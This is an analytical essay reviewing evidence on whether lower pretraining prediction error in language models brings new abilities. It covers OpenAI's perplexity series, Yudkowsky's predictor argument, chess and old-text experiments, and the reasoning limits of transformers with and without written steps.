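People who said pretraining had hit a wall mixed up two claims. One was that prediction error would stop falling as developers added scale. The 2026 figures contradict this claim if the wall was supposed to be near GPT-4's level. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as evidence that pretraining had gone out of fashion but could still produce gains. GPT-4.5 had already provided similar evidence. According to thezvi, its base model scored about as well on OpenAI's test as the base model of GPT-5.5, which came out well into the 2026 decline in prediction error.

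GPT-4.5 gives some support to the other claim, that lower error had stopped bringing enough useful abilities to justify the expense. OpenAI had this base model, with its much lower error, in early 2025, but it showed nothing like the abilities that Pachocki associates with the models of 2026. However, GPT-5.5 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 was not, which suggests that a better base model may need heavy post-training before the improvement becomes obvious. That would count against scaling alone being enough, though base models could still matter a great deal.

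GPT-4.5 also makes the break in the trend look sharper than it was. OpenAI's lowest error to date fell in February 2025 and did not fall again until sometime in 2026. Part of the steep decline after GPT-5.2 only brought OpenAI's newer models back down to the error level that GPT-4.5, its largest model, had already reached.

### The fall since early 2026

At a rate of 0.156 a year, log-perplexity falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which is 1.5 times the entire drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments", and to a smaller extent to automation. He adds that AI systems had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The acceleration is therefore not the unusually good test of scaling it would have been if OpenAI had simply trained bigger networks on more text.

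In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) uses public reports to explain how OpenAI could have scaled up pretraining after two years of failing to do so. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest large model, while outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. That left enough time to fix the earlier problems, apply two years of accumulated improvements and then use the idle computing capacity for one or more larger runs. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation and criticises the METR analysis for leaving it out.

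The drop in error came from better methods as well as from more parameters and data, whatever the exact mixture. A developer who uses 100 times as much compute as before with the same method could reach the same log-perplexity as one who uses 10 times as much with a method that is 10 times as efficient. Only the first would have tested scaling alone, and an outsider could not tell from the scores which developer had done so. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. On that chart, the models should lie along one smooth curve if only scale had changed, but the newer ones should fall below the curve through the older ones if methods had improved.

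OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so nobody outside the company can draw that chart. The nearest thing to evidence on size is a remark by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026). The company's current models come in four sizes, called Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra, and Sanders says size alone explains much of the variation in their performance. Bigger ones are more reliable, recall obscure facts better and cost more per token. These are post-trained products, but models from one company and one generation probably share more of their methods than GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 do, so his remark is a little closer to a comparison of size than the series is. He gives no measurements.

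Pachocki's best evidence for the importance of the base model comes from mathematics. For more than a year, OpenAI had been evaluating its models partly by giving them open problems. When it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Since OpenAI had been running the same kind of test for so long, the change is hard to attribute to better questions. The essay leaves out whether OpenAI also changed the post-training. If post-training stayed much the same, the better base model probably made the difference. But developers usually improve both, which would make it harder to tell how much each contributed.

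Other measures rose less than one might expect from such a fall in error. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined OpenAI's data on the length of real tasks inside the company that its models can finish 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. User feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted. On the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.2, though Fable led when run at its maximum setting.

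A tie with Anthropic doesn't show that OpenAI gained nothing from lower prediction error, because rivals' base models may have improved just as much in 2026. The complaint about judgement is more relevant to research. An open problem can be stated exactly, but a researcher often has to decide what is worth doing without being told. Models can get better at solving stated problems without getting equally better at making such decisions, even if better prediction helps with both.

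### How far to trust the measurements

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. It could happen in several ways, which would distort different parts of the curve.

The most technical one concerns the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with about 100,000 possible tokens, and GPT-4o moved to one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict because each contains more text. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that was no better at predicting the code as a whole would go from an error of 0.91 per token to about 0.96. An unchanged error per token after the switch could therefore hide an improvement of about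 0.05, a third of the distance from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76.

The essay does not mention a correction for this. If there was none, OpenAI's base models improved somewhat more between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than the chart shows, and post-training alone accounts for less of the progress in those years. The switch can't explain the drop in 2026, which began long after GPT-4o.

Another doubt is the size of the test set, which thezvi says OpenAI admits is small. This matters less for comparisons between models because they are all tested on the same code. If the sample happens to contain many hard passages, every model's prediction error rises, and the differences between models change much less. A bigger concern is that the small sample comes from one company's files, so it may not resemble other data.

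Researchers recognised long before OpenAI published its series that a low error on one kind of text may not carry over to others. For that reason, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text in 546 domains of English and code, from individual Reddit communities to programming languages. OpenAI's series covers only one domain, Python code, which is not an obvious choice for judging scientific reasoning. A model that became much better at predicting this code might have learned to track complicated logic across many files, or it might have learned which helper functions OpenAI's programmers often call.

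The training data could also skew the results. Pachocki excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and the same concern may apply to a lesser degree within the series. Raschka gives finding out how much code to include as an example of the dull work behind better pretraining. A developer that raised the share of code would do better on OpenAI's test without enlarging the network, but the model's ability to reason about chemistry might hardly change. Newer models may also have seen more code that dates from the years when OpenAI's programmers wrote the test files and shares their libraries and habits. Nobody has shown that either effect is large here, but both would make recent base models look better on this test than they are in general.

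Pachocki adds that nobody knows the floor for this code. If it is 0.4, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about 29% of the error that a better model could remove. If it is 0.65, the same fall removed about 58%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. This is plausible, because the last errors to go should be in the passages that are hardest to work out. But it makes his proposal harder to refute, since he could count either a large or a small fall in log-perplexity as a large advance.

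### Microsoft's score on the same test

Pachocki says one weakness of perplexity is that it is hard to compare between companies. The day after his essay appeared, Hindustan Times noted that no other lab's figures were available.

Microsoft soon supplied one when its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, whose statement thezvi reproduces, reported that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the test and both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman noted that this was a special case and suggested *bits per byte* for other companies. This measure divides the number of bits needed to store a text by the length of the original file in bytes, so it does not depend on the tokenizer.

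Microsoft presumably trained on less code in OpenAI's house style than OpenAI did, so its model's score of 0.819 is some evidence that the test measures more than familiarity with that style. Suleyman did not give the model's size, and even with it, a single score could not show how error changes with scale.

By the end of November, thezvi could name only Microsoft as having followed OpenAI's example, and he called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. He quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspected that Anthropic had shown METR similar figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but does not confirm that this evidence included perplexity scores. thezvi also mentions a possible legal reason for Anthropic's silence. The company had just sold shares to the public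 and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law makes new disclosures risky.

A second long series would be valuable because companies changed their methods at different times. If Anthropic's base-model error had also been flat before late 2025 and its abilities had still risen sharply with more RL, nostalgebraist's explanation would look much stronger. If the error had fallen when the abilities rose, better pretraining would be a serious rival explanation.

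### Whether lower error produced the new abilities

Lower error may not have caused the abilities, even if all the numbers are right. Nearly everything about AI improved between 2022 and 2026, including chips, data, post-training and the skill of the people working on it, so any of these would correlate with any other. thezvi raises this objection about the mathematical results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a narrower point from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can be good at predicting what people write about a subject that most people get wrong.

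There is still good reason to think the connection is more than coincidence. Among smaller published models, those with lower error also tend to do better on benchmarks, and when error is equal, a model's size seems to matter much less. Dates alone would not produce that pattern. Karnofsky also sketches a plausible mechanism, in which better prediction comes to require reasoning.

A smooth decline in error can also lead to a sudden gain in ability. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and every step must be right. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the whole proof about 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will finish about 61% of the time. If you check only finished proofs, this modest improvement per step looks like a new skill. This might be what happened in OpenAI's Slack thread, though RL can also make individual steps more reliable.

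The table's thresholds are much weaker evidence, because Pachocki assigned the abilities to them after seeing what the models could do. Prediction error falls steadily, so it will have some value when a new ability appears, whether or not that value is significant. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said more bluntly in a reply that thezvi quotes that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

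The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is different because Pachocki named it in advance. If log-perplexity keeps falling at 0.156 a year, OpenAI should reach that range about five or six months after the model at 0.76. At the rate before February 2026, it would take about three years. But the forecast isn't tied to a particular ability, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. The forecast would be a much better test if OpenAI said beforehand what it expected. For example, it could predict that a base model at 0.70, given only a prompt and room to write out its reasoning, could choose a worthwhile experiment in a field where the answer was still unknown.

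## Whether predicting human text can teach more than the text shows

OpenAI's GPT series suggests that lower prediction error brings new abilities, at least after further training. Some people expect those abilities to stop at the level of the people who wrote the training text, because they think a network that learns to predict human writing can at best learn to write like a human. Others think that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, so training would keep rewarding improvement well past the human level.

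### When prediction is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) makes the best-known case that predicting human text can teach a model more than the text shows. Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder. He doesn't expect language models to manage this with large primes. He uses the example to argue that a predictor may need to be more capable than the author it is predicting.

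A commenter on LessWrong used a more manageable case, a weak *hash function*. A hash function scrambles an input into a code, and a good one is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. In a toy version, a writer picks 58, multiplies it by 37 and keeps the last two digits of the result, 46. The writer then writes "46, 58", with the code before the input. A model that has read "46" could give each of the hundred possible inputs a probability of 1%, for an error of about 4.6. It could bring the error close to zero by multiplying the code by 73 and keeping the last two digits, which always recovers the input. The model would then have learned an operation that nobody performed in producing the text.

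This example also shows how a predictor differs from an imitator. An imitator that makes up its own list can pick 58 privately, compute 46 and print the two in the usual order, producing a list that looks exactly like a human's. In pretraining, however, the 46 comes from someone else's list, and the model's error depends on the probability it gives to that person's 58.

Scientific papers contain many passages that are harder to predict than to write. Suppose Alice switches off a neuron in her network and writes that the network's accuracy on dates fell to 61%. She read that figure off a screen, but to predict it, a model would need to know something about the network that Alice learned only by running an experiment. Yudkowsky also points to news reports of events nobody foresaw, and to text that someone polished for hours but the model must predict one token at a time.

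These examples show that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Real models will improve that far only if such passages are common enough and a network of feasible size can learn the method that predicts them. Training rewards reversing a strong hash as much as reversing a weak one, but a network that can't learn the method will spread its probability over all the possible inputs and use its parameters for something else. Another LessWrong commenter suggested training models on hashes of varying strength to see at what strength the models stop learning to reverse them.

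Yudkowsky also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected that being a human has no maximum score either, since people could always get better at predicting what they see or at reaching their goals. Comparing the two tasks requires fixing a level of performance for each. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is surely harder than getting through an ordinary day, but no real model predicts that well.

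Others objected to the essay's title because we can't infer how a finished network works from its training task. A network trained to predict text might still produce it by imitating people. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction between what a system learned from and what it is. It argues that if a language model is a mere next-token predictor, then by the same standard a person is a predictor of the next sensation.

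### What a perfect predictor would write

The argument for a ceiling is that a perfect predictor of web text would reproduce the distribution of web text, which contains no superhuman research. This is because prediction error is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

Suppose someone prompts this model with "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". Even if the network had derived a cure, it would also have learned that nobody had one when people wrote its training text. The likeliest continuations would therefore be an advertisement for a supplement or a remark about how far off a cure remains, and the model would give the real cure a low probability.

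Predicting human text also means predicting its mistakes. If Alice drops a minus sign in one derivation out of ten, a weak model may write the correct sign every time because it has learned only the general rule. A better predictor learns when she is likely to drop the sign and reproduces the error, so it predicts her text more accurately but does worse algebra. To predict her mistake, though, the network may first have had to work out the correct sign. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a person's errors without being equally prone to them.

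The two arguments are therefore partly about different things. Yudkowsky's is about what a network has to compute internally, and the argument for a ceiling is about the text it outputs. Both could be right, in which case the network would contain knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Careful prompting might help, but if the prompt needs almost as much detail as the answer, the person who wrote it has done most of the research.

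The argument for a ceiling also assumes that prompts resemble the training text. Training penalises errors only in the contexts it contains, so even a perfect score doesn't determine what the model does elsewhere. A prompt that claims to open a textbook from 2050 is fairly familiar, because the web has science fiction and forum posts that begin that way, and a good predictor would continue it like one of those. But no web page has anything like Alice's unpublished measurements, so the continuation of a prompt containing them depends on how the network generalises. It may have learned how neural networks behave, or only how papers about them sound. Original research constantly produces such prompts, so we can't tell from a perfect predictor's behaviour on web text whether a base model could do it.

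Human text also contains information that humans didn't produce. The 61% in Alice's notes, for example, came from her network, and she only copied it down. A sufficiently good predictor would forecast many experimental results better than the experimenters could, and those forecasts would be useful for choosing which experiments to run. A person, or a program around the model, would still have to ask for the forecasts and choose the experiments.

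Even a model that predicts a fixed body of text ideally can't tell apart explanations that fit the text equally well, and adding parameters doesn't change this. If the people who take a certain medicine also tend to exercise more, their health records may never show which of the two helped. Scientists use experiments to tell such explanations apart. A model that only reads can at best divide its probability among the explanations that fit, and more text of the same kind would leave it just as uncertain.

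### The missing record of research

A model can learn to predict research only from what researchers write down, and they leave out most of what they do. Suppose Alice tries forty experiments over six months. Thirty-seven fail or are badly designed, and her paper presents the other three as if they had followed naturally from the question. A model that learns from papers like hers would greatly overestimate how often experiments work. These papers also contain few examples of someone giving up a hypothesis, which is a large part of research.

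Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, use the term *passive data* for text that contains the outcome of reasoning without the reasoning. Records of Go games are passive because they list the moves but not the reasons for them. The equation "3 × 4 = 12" is also passive, whereas "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12" shows a method that the model could use on other numbers. Han and colleagues accept that a network might work out the method from the answers alone, but they think it is more likely to memorise answers or pick up patterns that fail on unfamiliar problems.

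The researchers tested a small version of this with an openly available Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to choose which of four vectors was at right angles to a given one. Before further training, it got 89% of the test questions right. After training on questions with bare answers and then RL, it got 100% on the training questions but only 80% on the test questions. With RL alone, it got 94% on the training questions and 93% on the test questions. Practising on bare answers had taught the model to reply at once, so during RL it never wrote out any steps that a reward could improve. This is one small model on one narrow task, but the result fits the idea that practice on finished answers can discourage reasoning.

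One remedy is to infer the missing thinking and train on it. Call the text so far x, the next passage y and the unwritten thinking between them z. The probability of the next passage is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible train of thought. A developer could have the model propose several trains of thought for each passage and reinforce those that make the real next passage more likely. If Alice's next step had a probability of 2% without any intermediate thinking and 30% after a good guess at what she was thinking, the error on that step would fall from 3.9 to 1.2.

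A model that can see y while it guesses z may write "Alice will now test neuron 112", which makes the next passage nearly certain but explains nothing. To prevent this, the developer has to penalise thoughts that would have been unlikely for someone who had read only x. Even then, the model may learn to invent tidy justifications, since several different trains of thought can lead to the same sentence. The method also needs published text to check guesses against, and no published passage follows the thoughts behind Alice's thirty-seven failures.

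It is debatable whether this would still be scaling alone. All the outside information comes from human text and the aim is still to predict it, but training would now reward the model for useful reasoning. That changes the method more than repeating the same text or raising weight decay does.

### Models that outplay the players they learned from

Chess allows a direct test of whether a model can surpass the people it learned from, because players have ratings. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess. The networks never saw a board or the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and another from those up to 1500. The researchers then rated each network from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

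The networks that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. These are substantial gains, since a player with a 200-point advantage scores about three points out of four under the usual rating formula. They appeared only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1 the network picks each move with the probability it predicts for that move, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely one.

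To see why this helps, suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of twelve bad moves at random. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the most likely move, which is always the best one here because each bad move has only a 5% chance. The result is in effect a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, some change like lowering the temperature is necessary to beat the best expert. If every expert is equally likely to have written about any given position, an ideal predictor at temperature 1 is an average of the experts, so it can't beat the best of them.

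Voting works only if people make different mistakes. The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, probably because better players vary less in the moves they choose. The researchers found that this variety, measured in common positions, fell as the rating limit rose. They also state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert, since their models only removed errors.

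A follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), examined other ways a model can outdo its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partly false beliefs about it, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. Voting among the experts worked well when their errors were independent. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, although each expert knew 20% of the facts.

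A model can also gain by learning whom to trust. Suppose a cryptographer and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture will be right 82% of the time in both fields, while either expert alone averages 50%. This doesn't even require a low temperature. Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two experts a and b, the model can beat both only if

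E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is the quality of an expert's answer to a question, g is the share of text on that question that the expert wrote, and the average is over the test questions. People must, on balance, write more about what they know better. If the cryptographer and the lawyer each wrote half the text in both fields, the model would also be right only half the time.

Neither mechanism helps a model much with original research. Voting would suppress an idea that only one physicist in a hundred had. Identifying reliable sources gives a model unusual breadth, but only on questions that someone can already answer.

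The third mechanism in the study is closer to research because it combines facts that are spread across different experts. One expert may know which country a person was born in and another may know that country's capital, so only the model could name the capital of the person's birth country. Abreu and colleagues argue that a network will learn to join facts like this when reusing them is simpler than memorising every combination. This matters a great deal if nearly all research combines existing ideas, as the defender of the AI Scientist claimed. But the question about the capital specifies which facts to join, and researchers usually have to find that out for themselves.

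### Models trained only on old text

A harder test is to train a model on text from before some discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat a question from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether a model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. For comparison, they trained a model with the same design and compute on modern web text.

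They report no rediscoveries, only simpler measurements. When they gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, it predicted the text less well for events after 1930, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. It also did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap. The two models were similar in basic language skills and arithmetic.

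The most informative test was programming, which did not exist in 1930. The researchers put a few Python functions into the prompt as examples, asked for a new one and allowed 100 attempts per problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation.

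We would learn little if a model as small as talkie failed to discover relativity. Talkie took about 2×10²² FLOP to train, a thirtieth of Chinchilla's compute and perhaps 1/2,500 of MAI-Base-2's. *Machina Mirabilis*, a similar project by Michael Hla, asks whether a model trained on text from before 1900 can work out quantum mechanics. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, its model has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from roughly 22 billion tokens, which would take almost fifty times less compute than talkie. Poor transcription is also a limit, since Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages as from human ones. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as able as GPT-3.5.

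A success would need careful checking too. Talkie can give information about Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War, so later text got into its training data despite filtering. The chat version was exposed to more modern influence, because the researchers used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Only the base model, listed separately on the project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, gives a fair test of prediction alone. The questioner can also supply the difficult idea, for example by asking whether light might come in packets. In a stricter test, the model would request its own experiments, and experts would provide only results that people could have obtained at the time.

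### Reward during pretraining

Han and colleagues doubt that prediction will teach sufficiently general reasoning at any scale. They propose training a network with rewards from the start. This would not work in ordinary language, because an untrained network would almost never produce a good answer by chance. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers. They would therefore begin with artificial puzzles that use very few tokens, make the puzzles gradually harder, and then transfer the reasoning skills to language. A separate memory would hold factual knowledge.

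Han and colleagues model this with the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human players and then improved through RL, whereas its successor AlphaZero used RL alone and became stronger. Since the two programs differed in other ways, Han and colleagues ran their own comparison on a 9×9 board. The network trained only with RL won every game against one that had only imitated the top 100 players. Against networks that imitated first and then had RL, it won 66% or 92% of games, depending on the strength of a penalty that kept the other network close to its original imitation.

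The penalty weakens the comparison. Developers use one with language models because otherwise the models can learn to earn rewards with gibberish, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that without it, and with unlimited training, both methods could arrive at the same strategy. So the Go result shows that staying close to human play hurts performance, but not that learning from human play first does permanent damage. Go also has a reward that is exact and easy to compute, which most research questions lack.

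Han and colleagues' tests of existing models are also mixed evidence. They asked models to write simple programs in two deliberately awkward programming languages, giving the rules and some examples in the prompt. In the first language, with ten examples, GPT-4o could print a two-letter word 13% of the time and o1 65% of the time, but o1 could sort a five-item list only 1% of the time and GPT-4o never could. In the second, Befunge, both printed words well but neither could compute a factorial. Reasoning that works in Python evidently did not transfer easily. But o1, by far the best in the first language, had gone through ordinary pretraining followed by RL, the sequence Han and colleagues think traps a model. GPT-4o and o1 are both post-trained systems from 2024, and later ones may do better.

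Han and colleagues raise further doubts about their own proposal. Generating training data through trial and error takes far more compute than training on existing text, and puzzles may teach habits too narrow for language. Knowledge and reasoning may also be impossible to separate. Their experiments give reason to think that rewards help with reasoning, which most developers already believe, but their case against pretraining on text is much weaker.

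### Whether imitation can teach a system to keep learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection that would apply even if researchers wrote everything down. A person who works on a problem for months comes to understand things that made no sense to her at first, because her brain changes as she learns. A base model's parameters stop changing when training ends. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that such a model can't imitate months of learning, because it would have to do with fixed parameters what the person did through changes in her brain.

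Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. He predicts that a model trained on text with every trace of the subject removed, then given several textbooks on it in the prompt, would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which depends on knowing what a matrix is. A human masters these ideas one at a time over weeks, but he says the model has to work them all out again for each token it produces, within the fixed number of steps its network allows.

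One commenter replied that the model could build up its understanding in writing. For example, it could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself and use that to learn the next idea. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's own notes are just more text it would have to understand from scratch. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this, but thought RL might teach them to write more useful notes. He also doubted that automating AI research would require ideas as new as linear algebra was, given how much models already know and how many easy improvements remain. If he is right, the limit Byrnes describes would affect the most original work, but models could still do a great deal of other research.

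Another way around the problem is to let the model's parameters keep changing. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports a method that let a single model learn several skills in sequence from demonstrations without getting worse at the earlier ones. Byrnes would not count this as evidence against his view, since the lasting learning in such systems comes from a program that keeps retraining the model, not from anything the model learned by imitation. He seems right to separate the two when the question is about scale, because a system that retrains itself as it works is not just a larger base model.

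Byrnes says nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment. Talkie's programming test is a small version of it, with Python as the missing subject and a handful of examples in place of the textbooks. The one-line programs are roughly what Byrnes would expect, and the slow improvement with scale is what his critics would hope for. Putting a whole programming manual in the prompt of a much larger model trained on old text would be a better test.

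## How much reasoning a base model does in one pass and in writing

Byrnes and his critics disagree about how far a model with fixed parameters can get by thinking before each token or by writing notes to itself. Part of this question can be answered mathematically, because the design of today's language models limits how many steps they can take in a row before producing a token. A model can in principle get past this limit by writing, but how well base models do this has to be measured.

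### Why a single pass has a limit

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text. Each layer updates every token's list, using the lists that the layer below produced for that token and the tokens before it. After the top layer, the network converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. One trip through the stack is a *forward pass*.

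Suppose Alice's notes list connections between neurons in scrambled order (neuron 7 feeds neuron 31, neuron 31 feeds neuron 12, and so on), and the model has to name the neuron at the end of the chain. If each layer follows one link, a network with 96 layers, like GPT-3, can follow at most 96 links before it has to answer. A longer text gives each layer more to compute in parallel but doesn't add layers.

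Making a network bigger adds relatively few sequential steps to a single pass, because most of the new parameters make the layers wider. From the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-3, the number of parameters grew about 1,400-fold, but the number of layers grew only eightfold, from 12 to 96.

If the model writes "7, 31, 12" before answering, those tokens become part of the text it reads. Each written token adds another pass through all the layers, and the next pass can start from neuron 12.

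### A problem that outgrows any number of layers

A twelve-sided die has 60 orientations, because any of its twelve faces can be on top and the die can then sit in five positions. If someone reads out a list of rotations, you can work out the final orientation by following them one at a time. You can't just count how often each rotation occurs, because the order matters. Tipping the die and then spinning it gives a different result from spinning it first.

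He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on this problem, which mathematicians call the word problem of the group A5. Among networks that had to answer at once, one with two layers failed at 16 rotations and one with four layers failed at 64, while one with eight layers was still right 89% of the time at 64. The two-, four- and eight-layer networks could track only about the first 8, 30 and 110 rotations, however long the list. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with meaningless filler tokens, which carry no result from one pass to the next, accuracy fell to about 1.7%, the rate for guessing among 60 orientations.

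For comparison, He and colleagues used a version in which order doesn't matter, like moving a clock hand around 60 positions. The small networks solved it without writing anything down, even for 128 moves, because one layer can add up many numbers at once.

A network could also take a shortcut on the die problem by combining neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which would cover 128 rotations in seven rounds. A model with dozens of layers therefore has enough depth for very long lists. Yet when He and colleagues gave a verbal version of the problem to Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, none scored above 3% without writing out their reasoning, even with only four rotations. The models did just as badly on the clock version, which needs little depth. They had learned far less than their layers would allow, so their failure on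 short lists isn't evidence of the theoretical limit.

### What written steps add in principle

The main formal result comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They asked which problems a transformer can solve at every input length if it can write a limited number of tokens before answering. The limit can grow with the input length, n.

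| Tokens written before the answer | For n = 1,000 | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| about log n | about 10 | at most slightly more, with no known practical example |
| about n | 1,000 | following any machine with a fixed number of states, such as the die |
| about n² | 1,000,000 | deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
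| any fixed power of n | varies | every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps, such as systems of linear equations |

The proof of the positive part shows how a transformer can imitate a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each written token records one step of the machine. The transformer uses these records to compute what is now in the machine's memory, so it can carry out t steps by writing t tokens.

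Merrill and Sabharwal's result assumes numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text, and their construction uses an idealised way of looking back at earlier text and a slightly modified layer design. The claim that a transformer can't solve the die problem at every length without writing out intermediate steps depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits that most computer scientists believe. This claim rules out only perfect performance on inputs of any size, so a particular model may still do well on all the inputs it is likely to see.

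Later work has not changed this picture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that in essentially all known results, transformers that write no intermediate steps can compute only what circuits of fixed depth can, while those that can write without limit can simulate any Turing machine.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove only that suitable parameters exist, and pretraining may never find them. Qwen3-32B, which has had extensive post-training, was right 62% of the time with four rotations and only 29% with eight, even with no limit on how much it could write. In theory, it could handle any number. No known barrier rules out research-level reasoning in a transformer that can write, but more parameters and text won't necessarily produce it.

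### How much models work out without writing

The best-controlled measurements use planning puzzles. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a map of several equally long corridors leading out of one room, with the connections listed in random order. The model had to name the first door on the way to a given end point. Since the corridors look alike near the start, the only dependable method is to trace the route, usually backwards from the end. Xu and colleagues counted a model as able to plan to a given depth if it did clearly better than chance at that depth.

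A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training on the puzzle. With its written reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 reached seven steps when given a few examples in the prompt. From instructions alone it reached five, only one more than GPT-4o reached, also from instructions alone. Larger models did handle many more corridors at once, so scale increased the breadth of their search more than its depth.

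The models were limited mainly by what they could discover from training. Models that Xu and colleagues trained only on six-step puzzles never beat chance, but models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some eight-step puzzles. In earlier work by others, even small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when training included easy puzzles along with hard ones. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write the route down, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

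Another test is more favourable to scale. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, told 18 chat models to reply in English if one statement was true and in another language if a different statement was true, so each model had to decide which statement was true before writing its first word. GPT-4.5 did best, choosing correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 21.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.5 was a disappointment as a product, so this result supports the idea that its lower prediction error brought abilities its ordinary answers did not show.

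The two findings are compatible. Most of Hagendorff and Fabi's questions take only two or three steps, but they cover arithmetic, physical causes, idioms and what other people believe. A larger model can do better on them because it has learned more facts and more kinds of problem, even if it can't take more steps in a row. Hagendorff and Fabi also could not rule out that the models used shortcuts based on the wording.

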